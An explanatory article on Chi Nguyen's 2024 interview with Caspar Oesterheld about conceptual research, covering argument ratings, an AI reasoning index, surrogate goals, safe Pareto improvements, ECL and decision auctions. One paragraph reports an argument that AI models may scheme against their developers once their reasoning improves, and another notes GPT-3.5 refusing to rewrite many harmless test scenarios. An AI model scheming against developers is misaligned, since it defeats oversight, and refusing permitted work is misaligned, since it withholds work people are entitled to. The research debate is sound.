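# How to do conceptual research: Chi Nguyen's 2024 interview with Caspar Oesterheld

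## What is the interview, and what counts as conceptual research?

Conceptual research is work on questions where researchers have no agreed method and can't check their answers against the truth. They make progress by weighing arguments. Most of philosophy is conceptual research, as is much of decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and of the study of risks from advanced AI. On 14 May 2024, Chi Nguyen published a write-up of a conversation with Caspar Oesterheld about how he does such research. She posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good.

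Nguyen interviewed Oesterheld because she had often felt confused about what to do in her own attempts at conceptual research, and he had come up with two of the ideas she rated most important in her field. One was evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea of helping the values of distant agents who reason as you do, because helping them is evidence that they help yours. The other was the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how players play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. SPIs grew out of an earlier idea, surrogate goals, which a designer gives an agent so that threats target those goals instead of what the agent's principal cares about. The interview reconstructs how Oesterheld arrived at surrogate goals, ECL and decision auctions, in which experts bid on how well their recommended act will turn out and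 the best bid determines the act. It ends with notes on his working habits.

Most of the interview is a list of points in Nguyen's words, with some of Oesterheld's phrases in quotation marks and some of her own comments labelled "editor's note". The exception is the story of how he came to work on AI, which he wrote himself after the conversation and Nguyen copied almost verbatim, in the first person. Nguyen warns that the reasoning steps she lists for decision auctions are highly idealised. Oesterheld's account of ECL also calls for some caution, because in 2024 he was recalling a train of thought nearly a decade old. He published his paper on ECL in 2017, about two years after he had the idea.

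Oesterheld was then in academia. According to his MATS profile, *Caspar Oesterheld* (MATS is an AI safety fellowship programme he has mentored for), he took his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was also assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. Nguyen was working on ECL. A few months before the interview, she and Will Aldred had published *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL in which they call Oesterheld's 2017 paper the best resource on the topic. So she already knew his ideas from working on them, and she admired his work. Both now work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

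### What makes a question conceptual

Nguyen uses the term "conceptual research" in the interview without defining it, but she and Oesterheld later co-wrote a paper that does, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025). It calls a question conceptual if, roughly, we have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. The requirement that argument can help excludes questions that are merely unanswerable, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning of his death.

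The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain mathematical function equals zero, may be much harder to think about than whether human beings have free will. But a proof would settle it, and anyone with the training could check that proof line by line, whatever they believed beforehand. No document of that sort could settle the dispute over free will. Many empirical questions are like mathematical ones in this respect. It is hard to establish whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, but researchers know what kind of study would do so.

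A single subject often contains both mathematical and conceptual questions. Voting theorists use mathematics to work out whether a list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself, but deciding which requirements the rule ought to meet is conceptual work. Oesterheld's subjects are mixed in the same way. A theorem in one of his papers usually rests on an earlier judgement, which can't be proved, that the formal model captures what people cared about.

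Cotton-Barratt (2026) draws the line a little differently. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, he uses "conceptual" for theoretical or judgement-driven work on what AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) should aim for and how to get there, as opposed to designing and running experiments. He puts benchmark design closer to the conceptual side because somebody has to judge what is worth measuring. He is dividing up the work within one field, while Cooper and colleagues sort questions by how people could answer them. The narrower 2025 definition is more useful here because it explains why the work is hard to learn.

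### How to judge an argument when nobody knows the answer

Cooper and colleagues think some opinions are better than others even when no one can check the conclusions. People who will never agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree that a particular objection to it is serious, or that it misses the point. To test this, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of those texts, and rated each critique by hand from 0 to 1.

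To reach an overall rating, the raters start with the product of two other ratings, centrality and strength, and then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, someone might argue that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, and that either one would make Z true, so Z has a 75 per cent chance. A critic who refutes X lowers Z's chance to 50 per cent. That removes a third of the original confidence, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one third.

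One of their examples concerns the old problem of whether a statement about what ought to be the case can follow from statements about what is the case. An imaginary author claims to have done it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion does follow. And both premises look like plain description, one of a woman's state of mind and the other of her reliability.

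One critic objects that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". The objection is wrong, though it sounds plausible, because the premise only reports a belief. One can report a belief without sharing it, as a historian does when writing that Roman doctors believed in the four humours, so even someone who thinks there are no moral truths could accept the premise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen each rated the critique 1.00 for centrality, since the argument would fail if the objection were correct. They rated its strength between 0.00 and 0.10 and gave it overall ratings between 0.00 and 0.05.

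Another critic challenges the claim that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. For the conclusion to follow, that claim must cover her moral beliefs too. Anyone who accepts it therefore accepts that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do, which is a moral rule even though the claim looks descriptive. The argument thus contained an "ought" from the start, where few readers would look for it. The same three raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.00 overall, and they didn't have to decide whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is" to do so.

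The mistake in the weaker critique is easy to make. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 AI model, gave the critique an overall score of 0.9 on the grounds that the premise "smuggles in normative content". The model matched the argument to a familiar fallacy without checking whether the argument committed it.

Aunt Dahlia is a clear-cut case, however, and the raters were colleagues. Cooper and colleagues ran a harder test, in which four people rated the same 52 critiques and two more rated some of them, at first without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, never merely because the others disagreed. On the critiques that all six had rated, each person's average distance from the group's final average was between 0.06 and 0.15 for first scores and between 0.04 and 0.07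 for final scores. They nearly agreed even on the strength of a critique whose conclusion some of them accepted and others rejected, which is good evidence that judging an argument differs from agreeing with its conclusion.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free because only interference by others can do that. The critic asks the reader to compare a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. It appeals directly to intuition, and the raters' intuitions differed. The authors concede that other raters might have produced different results, and six people who already work or talk together are not a strong sample of philosophers. Still, the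 ratings show that conceptual work has standards that careful people can apply and can also get wrong.

### Why advice is hard to come by

Standards of this kind develop slowly, though, because conceptual researchers get little clear feedback. A chemist learns that an idea is bad when the reaction fails, and a programmer finds out within seconds. A conceptual researcher who has spent a month on a bad idea may hear nothing, or may hear from colleagues who disagree about what was wrong with it. Cooper and colleagues took between five and fifteen minutes on average to rate one short critique, and judging a research programme takes years.

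This affects advice about method as much as the research itself. To know whether long walks or wide reading help, one would need to compare the results of people who do these things with the results of people who don't, and those results are hard to score. Trustworthy advice is therefore likely to be scarce, and Nguyen's confusion fits that expectation, though it hardly proves it. A newcomer can still find someone whose ideas other researchers have taken up and ask how the ideas came about. The answer is testimony from a single case, though that is more than most newcomers have.

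### Measuring the skill in AI models

Nguyen and Oesterheld have since worked on the same difficulty in AI models. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) observe that AI training relies on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models tend to do worse on questions whose answers nobody can verify by experiment or proof. Much of the work of reducing risks from AI involves such questions, so they want to improve models' conceptual reasoning and need a way to measure it. Their index, built in collaboration with Anthropic, combines three benchmarks.

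| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate critiques as the human experts did | 1,461 arguments against 560 positions | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Give mutually consistent probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions | 567 hand-checked constraints | 20% |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions | 20% |

LMCA is a larger successor to the collection with Aunt Dahlia in it. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, a model's score on LMCA is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. ACCoRD doesn't need expert verdicts on the questions themselves. For example, if one copy of a model puts the probability of A at 30 per cent and another copy puts the probability of "A and B" at 40 per cent, their answers are inconsistent, whatever A and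 B are.

A perfect judge would score about 91 on the index rather than 100, because human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' disagreements with one another that flawless ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. Combined with full marks on the other two benchmarks, that gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. On 10 August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The best scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, so the August figure will date quickly.

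williawa (2026) argues against the project in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*. On this view, today's AI models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of why they don't scheme against their developers. Supporters of the project accept that better reasoning could be dangerous but expect the safety benefit to be larger, and the dispute is itself conceptual, at least for now.

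The index leaves out what Oesterheld mostly discusses in the interview, which is how new ideas arise. It scores models on judging arguments supplied by others, on consistency, and on solving decision problems. Cooper and colleagues hope to add their method for scoring new arguments written by a model, but even that would measure objections to an existing text.

### Evidential decision theory and the prisoner's dilemma

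Several of those ideas start from a puzzle about choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

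Now suppose the other player is your exact copy, in another room, facing the same choice. Your decision cannot cause your copy to do anything, but it is excellent evidence of what your copy will do, since you think alike. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, even if the act does not cause that outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. If you cooperate, you can expect 3*p* points. If you defect, you can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better news when 3*p* is larger than 5 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. So EDT can favour cooperating even if the other player is only a fairly similar reasoner, not an exact copy.

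Causal decision theory, the main rival to EDT, counts only what an act causes. You can't affect the other player's choice, so defecting adds between one and two points to your expected score, whatever the other player is likely to do. Defenders of causal decision theory object that followers of EDT choose good news over good results. Followers of EDT reply that they score 3 points when playing against their copies, while their critics score 1 against theirs.

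DTBench, the decision theory part of the index, contains many problems of this type, in which an agent's choice is informative about what similar agents do. According to Epoch AI, the 407 scored questions have objectively correct answers, and by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had answered 98 per cent of them correctly. Oesterheld and his colleagues wrote another 130 questions about which choice a model favours, including choices on which rival decision theories disagree. They leave these unscored because there is no correct answer.

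## How did surrogate goals come out of two years of work on bargaining?

Oesterheld spent the equivalent of six months of full-time work, spread over two years, on a bargaining problem in which two factions have access to powerful AI and want different things. For at least part of that time he worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which studied how to reduce suffering and later became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). Much of the work went into narrow projects, such as modelling how moral advocacy in China (persuading people there of certain values) would affect which bargaining problems arise. He thought these projects were important, though he may already have suspected that he wouldn't think so in ten years.

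On most days he also did some high-level thinking, about a research problem as a whole instead of one project within it. He did this on walks and in discussions, and it took up a double-digit percentage of his research time. Surrogate goals came out of one of these discussions, with Tobias Baumann, another researcher who took part in the institute's debates about threats.

### The familiar loop and the new branch

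Oesterheld told Nguyen that the conversation began with "the usual loops of reasoning about bargaining". An AI's values affect how well it bargains, so a faction might build an AI with values that give it an advantage, such as a hatred of giving in to threats. But that is only another way of bargaining aggressively, and the other faction can do the same or retaliate, which leads back to the original problem.

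This time Oesterheld wondered whether one could change the AI's values and "make it not so bad for the other side". Baumann explained the result with an example in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore makes herself care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, a goal that is otherwise pointless. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice pays as readily as before, Bob loses nothing by switching. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice is still alive.

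Baumann wanted such a goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive. If her new goal made threats less profitable, Bob might punish her for adopting it, and he would aim the punishment at her life, since that is what she cares about when she decides whether to change. If it made threats more profitable, she would face more of them. Alice may still lose her money under a neutral goal, because it removes only the harm from threats that Bob carries out.

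In his 2017 acknowledgements, Baumann credits Oesterheld with first raising the idea in a conversation between them. This matches what Oesterheld told Nguyen in 2024, so this part of the story doesn't depend on Oesterheld's memory alone.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and his doctoral supervisor, Vincent Conitzer, worked the idea out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), using the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each country can send an army or not, and can demand the desert or hold back. A country with an army invades a neighbour without one, which gives the invader 5 points and the victim −5, so arming is better whatever the other side does. Each parliament leaves the choice to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. By default, the two representatives arm and then decide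 whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

The parliaments can do better by instead telling their representatives to leave the armies at home, to choose only between demanding the desert and holding back, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. If both unarmed representatives demand the desert, no war actually follows, and each country gets 1 point. The payoffs below list Aliceland's points first.

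| Choices | With armies | Without armies, as the representatives must value it | Without armies, real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, the payoffs don't change. If the armed game would have ended in war with probability *p*, each country's expected gain is 4*p*, which is never negative, and neither country needs to know *p*. For example, if each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in sixteen, and each country could expect 0.75 points with armies and 1 point without.

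An ordinary agreement is harder to reach. If the countries discuss a treaty under which both hold back and get 1 point each, Aliceland may refuse because it expects Bobbesia to give way and hopes for 2, while Bobbesia may expect Aliceland to give way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players also have a reason to feign such confidence. The unarmed game avoids this disagreement because a country that expects to win 2 points with armies can expect to win 2 without them.

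Having the representatives treat an unarmed clash as worth −3 preserves both countries' bargaining positions. If they valued it at its true 1 point, each would do better by demanding than by holding back, whatever the other did, so both would always demand. Each country would then get 1 point, and a country that would have won 2 in the armed game would be worse off.

### What the argument assumes

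Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action when another is better whatever the opponent does, and that deleting such actions doesn't change how they play the game that remains. These assumptions let Oesterheld and Conitzer ignore the unarmed options in the original game. This reasoning would fail if the representatives could make further binding commitments of their own, or if they met repeatedly.

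They also assume that representatives play two games alike if the games have the same structure, whatever the actions are called. This is easier to doubt. Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, pointed out that people can settle on an option because it stands out, and different options may stand out in a game without soldiers. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. That is reasonable, but their model contains no such context, so anyone applying it has to judge whether two real situations are similar enough.

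Finally, each country's instruction must depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and collect 5 points. So each parliament tells its representative to play the unarmed game only if the other side has given the matching instruction, and otherwise to arm and demand. This works only if each side can see the other's instructions and rely on them, which countries rarely can. In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about risks from AI, Oesterheld said that very credible commitments are easier to imagine for AI systems, because people can give them any goals and change their source code.

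### The search for a general principle

Oesterheld now had what he called "this one weird trick" and wanted to know why it worked. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, he described the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and the name came from Baumann's post a year later. His paper with Conitzer appeared at a conference in 2021 and in a journal in 2022.

In that paper, threats and strange new goals are no longer essential. Oesterheld and Conitzer match each outcome of the original game with the outcome or outcomes that the representatives might reach in the new game. They prove that the new game is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) exactly when some matching leaves no player worse off at any outcome. Surrogate goals are one special case of SPIs. They also show that finding an SPI of the Demand Game type is NP-complete even for two players, which means that it is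 as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops a later and more flexible version called *token games*. The players write symbols on paper, reveal them at the same time, and promise to act in the real game according to the result. The only requirement is that outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, as a court does with a contract. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players also promise to destroy money, pay each other, or pay outsiders.

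One of their examples is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If both dare to keep going, each gets −9. Any other result gives the two of them 6 points in total. Under the scheme, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper. They then act in a way that earns the 6 points, whatever they wrote, and use payments to give each driver what the written choices would have earned on the road. If both wrote "dare", they must end up with −18 between them, which leaves 24 points over. An outsider gets these points, having bought the right to them in advance, and the drivers share the purchase price. Each driver faces the same incentives as before and gains half the price. If each would dare one time in six, both would dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a point. Only the outsider has to estimate that probability.

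Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced larger SPIs than earlier methods, and produced them far more often. But payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one SPI when several were available. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already conceded that choosing among SPIs can itself be a bargaining problem. They added that in games like the Demand Game, a player can accept whichever good SPI the other side wants, because all of them remove the war.

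The justification for SPIs still has a gap, which Oesterheld identified and CLR discusses in its 2026 research agenda on SPIs. An SPI makes everyone better off than some default way of playing would, but that doesn't explain why a player should choose it over a third strategy.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Ten years after the unpublished proposal, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal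 should give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as the same model without the goal would give in to the ordinary threat.

They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples, so that it would answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered the rewritten version in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals.
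- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

Fine-tuning matched the desired responses best, the three-step method came close, and prompting did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers checked, for example, whether models had become too eager to stop people burning money when nobody was threatening anyone. They roughly estimated that behaviour changed by 1 to 5 percentage points with the three-step method and about 9 with fine-tuning. With prompting, it changed by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned step by step and more than 10 if it did not.

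These results show that the behaviour is feasible, but they are dated. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and tested other models of that period, so the ranking may differ for current ones. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models only had to choose between giving in and refusing. In a real dispute, a target might respond to a smear campaign with advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burnt money would be.

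### When the threatener knows more

The experiments also don't show whether a threatener would choose the surrogate threat. If an agent cares equally about both targets and both threats cost the same, the threatener has no reason to prefer either. Baumann's 2018 post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a more serious difficulty. The threatener may have private information about the costs. Alice may think the sphere and the murder would cost Bob the same, while Bob knows that murder would be cheaper. He will then threaten her life, and the surrogate goal won't deflect the threat.

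Alice can respond by making the surrogate goal a more attractive target, so that Bob prefers it even if his private costs somewhat favour threatening her original goal. But this strengthens Bob's position, and she can expect to concede more. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this trade-off. Let *O* be Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat against Alice's original goal and *S* his payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only Bob knows these values, and he threatens the surrogate when *S* is greater than *O*. If carrying out a threat would do harm *T* to Alice, and Bob does so with probability *p*, the surrogate goal reduces her expected harm by *p* × *T* × P(*S* > *O*). Her bargaining loss is proportional to the average amount by which *S* exceeds *O*, counting cases where it doesn't as zero.

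Baumann's example draws *O* and *S* from bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the curves have the same average, the surrogate goal deflects half of the threats. If Alice raises the average of *S* by 2, it deflects 92 per cent, but her expected bargaining loss becomes about 3.6 times as large. Raising the average by another 1 deflects 98 per cent and increases the loss by almost half. So Alice can't get nearly complete protection with a negligible bargaining loss, as she could if she knew Bob's costs. However, her saving grows with *T*, while her bargaining loss does not. The objection therefore refutes the claim that a surrogate goal has no downside for its owner, but there is still a good case for using one against very harmful threats.

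### What the two years contributed

Oesterheld thinks that just spending a lot of time on bargaining was important, because it builds useful heuristics. A likely example is in his remarks to AXRP, where he worries less about games with one clearly good outcome, which the players can probably agree on, than about lopsided games with many stable outcomes and no obvious way to choose among them. A researcher who knows that this choice is the hard part can see the value of an idea that avoids it. But the time may have mattered more for recognising and developing the idea than for having it. CLR notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, independently considered something similar while writing about how to keep AI designs far from the very worst outcomes.

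The narrow projects kept Oesterheld working on bargaining. He doubts that anyone can think about a research area only at the highest level, and says that "you have to pass the time somehow". His account gives no other link between the China model and surrogate goals. He still thinks that without a visible path to impact, a researcher will struggle for motivation and may waste a lot of time on technical questions that have little to do with anything. He could see such a path for his own projects when he chose them, even if he later judged some of them less important.

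His remarks on thinking in loops are harder to apply. He finds it normal to go through the same reasoning for days, months or even years. A researcher usually returns to an argument because of what looks like a new angle, only to find that it is wrong or solves nothing new. Occasionally it leads to a new line of reasoning, and he would have missed surrogate goals if he had refused to revisit familiar arguments. Useful and wasted loops both begin with the feeling of having a new angle, so a researcher can't use that feeling to tell which kind they are in.

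A better test is to write the loop down in steps and see which step the new angle contradicts. The old reasoning about bargaining assumed that any change to an AI's values that helped its owner must hurt the other side, and Oesterheld rejected that assumption. A plan to make the AI even more stubborn would have contradicted none of the steps and led back to the same worry. The next thing to try is a small example. In the Demand Game, you can find with a few minutes of arithmetic that one outcome improves and none gets worse.

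This test benefits from hindsight, since Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote up the Demand Game years after the conversation. It may also be too strict for a half-formed idea, which can need several passes before anyone can say what it rules out. One success also doesn't show how often loops succeed, because nobody has counted Oesterheld's failed ones or interviewed the people who circled for two years and found nothing. The time loops take is easier to estimate. If high-level thinking took 20 per cent of his six months, all his loops together took at most about five weeks of full-time work, and a single walk takes an hour. A researcher therefore has time for many failed loops, as long as the narrow work continues alongside.

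## How did reading and conversation lead to ECL and decision auctions?

Surrogate goals came after two years of work on bargaining, but Oesterheld had the idea for ECL soon after a call with two people from the Foundational Research Institute. They discussed acausal interactions, in which agents who can't affect one another still have reason to take one another's choices into account, but they didn't discuss ECL itself. He kept thinking about the conversation, and the idea came to him hours later, or perhaps the next day. By then he had read a fair amount about decision theory and AI without researching either in depth, and he hadn't yet thought hard about what it means for distant agents' decisions to be correlated.

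### What ECL claims

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who reason alike get the same letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while answering D gives the sender $5. Each player earns more by answering D whatever the others do, but they each get $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D.

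Under EDT, sending C is better if it raises every other player's chance of sending C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, the threshold would fall to 0.00025 percentage points, so the size of the world matters. The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, so it may contain a vast number of agents who think somewhat as we do, and a weak correlation with each of them could be enough. In Oesterheld's example, your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, so you can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

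In an invented example, you and a faraway agent don't communicate, have different values, and each control the resources of your own region. If you use your region selfishly, your values gain 10 and the other agent's gain nothing. If you share it, both sets of values gain 7. The other agent has the same options. You each get 14 if you both share and 10 if neither does, but sharing always reduces your gain from your own region by 3. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent shares if you share, and *q* the probability that it shares if you don't. Sharing gives you 7 + 7*p* on average, and selfish use gives you 10 + 7*q*. Sharing is better when *p* − *q* is more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points.

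A LessWrong reader of the interview was puzzled by this because in a prisoner's dilemma against your twin, someone pays both players, which connects them, but nothing seems to connect two distant regions. The reply was that the payoffs are just the resulting states of the world, so nobody has to hand them out. If the other agent shares, the outcome is 7 better by your values because you care about what happens there, even if you never find out. But both agents must care about what happens in the other's region, and sharing must create more value than it gives up, as it does here.

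Oesterheld also argues that helping an agent that can't help you is evidence that other agents, who face a similar choice about you, will help you.

The argument is weaker if your choice is evidence only about near-copies of yourself, who probably have your values. In the example, you lose 3 whenever a distant agent with your values shares. Suppose your sharing raises the probability of sharing by *a* for each of *N* distant agents with your values, and by *b* for each of *M* with the other values. You then expect to gain 7*bM* and lose 3*aN* + 3, where the last 3 is the loss in your own region. That loss hardly matters if the other terms are large, so sharing is worthwhile when *bM*/*aN* is above 3/7. Halving both *a* and *b* leaves this ratio unchanged.

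Oesterheld responded to this worry in 2017 by arguing that agents can use the same decision theory to pursue very different goals. He conceded that it is difficult to draw firm conclusions without an agreed, formal decision theory. Researchers still dispute the ratio, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Causal decision theorists would reject the argument whatever the ratio.

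### Why the idea came so quickly

Oesterheld thinks three ideas he already had may have made the connection easier. Large worlds were a common topic among people who studied s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. He was also learning about AI and found it natural that agents of any intelligence could have almost any goals, so he could easily imagine agents with different values reasoning alike. And theoretical computer scientists often solve a problem by showing that it is really another problem, which made it easy to see many agents as facing versions of the same choice.

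Oesterheld finds ECL so obvious that he can hardly imagine learning about acausal interactions without thinking of it. His best guess is that it took someone in his position because the idea required "the exact right set of ideas salient in the same mind", and then someone to judge the combination important.

The history partly supports him. The basic argument for cooperating with similar reasoners is older than Hofstadter's 1983 article, and physicists had long discussed very large universes. Oesterheld calls these ideas inconsequential by themselves, and he lists a few earlier writers who had mentioned something close to the combination. So others had probably had the thought, or most of it. It seems to have been rarer to decide that it could change how to do the most good, and then spend two years on it. Still, nearly any idea seems obvious to someone who has thought about it for a decade,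 and the three notions are his reconstruction. Many people in the same circle must have had all three in mind.

### Writing from an outline

The report came out in August 2017. Oesterheld thinks he could have finished about six months earlier if he had prioritized speed more. He decided fairly early to write one big report and outlined it. Some of the text already existed, but he still had to write much of it. He did most of the research to fill gaps in the outline, and seldom out of curiosity.

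The contents list looks like the product of such a plan. The report, about a hundred pages long, covers why correlated agents should cooperate, then what distant agents might value, then what people on Earth should do about it, and ends with an appendix of side questions. Gaps are easier to see in an outline like this than in a loose set of essays. For example, anyone who wants to help distant agents has to guess what they want, so the report needed a chapter on values, with sections on biological and cultural evolution.

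But an outline also creates work, because every heading seems to need text. In hindsight, Oesterheld would have spent less time on technical sub-questions. He doesn't say which, but he may mean the 17 pages on how agents in unequal positions should compromise. In one problem, three players with different tastes own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake, and must send each other pieces without communicating. Many divisions would make all three better off, and it isn't clear which one a player's choice is evidence for. The question matters to the theory, but few readers need an answer to decide whether to take ECL seriously.

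Other researchers took up the idea, which Oesterheld had called multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL lists a group of pieces from 2023, several of them about whether our choices are evidence about the choices of distant AIs. The centre adds that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

### A question about building agents

Oesterheld reached decision auctions more deliberately. He began with the practical question of how to build an agent that follows EDT. His first lead was *Logical Induction* (2016), in which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Standard theories of rational belief assume that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth, which no real agent does. Garrabrant and colleagues instead imagine a market where computer programs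 trade bets on such statements, and treat the prices as probabilities. In a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they require that no efficiently computable trader can reliably make money by trading at these prices, and prove that a computer can generate prices that meet this requirement.

Garrabrant himself pointed out that an agent can fail even to choose $10 over $5 if it is built in the natural way, to take whichever act has the best predicted outcome in this market. Suppose one very rich trader bets that taking the $10 would be worth nothing and that taking the $5 would be worth $5. The agent follows the prices and takes the $5. The trader's bet on the $5 was accurate, and the bet on the $10 is void because the agent never took it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in every later round.

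Having the agent take each act at random once in a while would let someone settle the bets, but it is dangerous if some acts are disastrous, and it defeats the purpose of an EDT agent. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, the opponent tries to predict the agent and copy its choice. If both usually cooperate, each gets 3 points. When a random device makes the agent defect, the opponent can't have foreseen it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 5. The agent learns that defecting scores higher and starts to do it more often, the opponent learns to expect this, and they end up with 1 point each. EDT's reason for cooperating disappears because a random choice is no evidence of what the opponent will do.

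### The same problem in economics

Logical induction uses a kind of prediction market, so Oesterheld read the research on those markets. He found the same difficulty there and took this as a sign that he was on the right track. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets in 1999. In a decision market, a company opens one market for each option, chooses the option with the best forecast, and cancels all bets on the others. According to *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020), Othman and Sandholm were the first to notice, in 2010, that this gives forecasters bad incentives.

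*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast of the option it chooses. If she is honest, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change that forecast. If she says instead that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody will find out that she lied about wind, because the company won't try it. Researchers were still looking for ways around this problem in 2023, when *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* appeared.

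Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the company give every option some chance of being chosen and pay more for forecasts about the unlikely ones. For example, if it picks wind only 1 per cent of the time, it multiplies the score for a wind forecast by 100 when it does. The low probability and the larger score cancel out, so the expert does best by being honest about every option. Chen and colleagues also prove that the company must randomise to get this full honesty.

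The interview cites this paper as "Yiling et al., 2024", but Yiling is Chen's first name, and the paper appeared in June 2014. The 2024 date would put it four years after the paper it helped to inspire.

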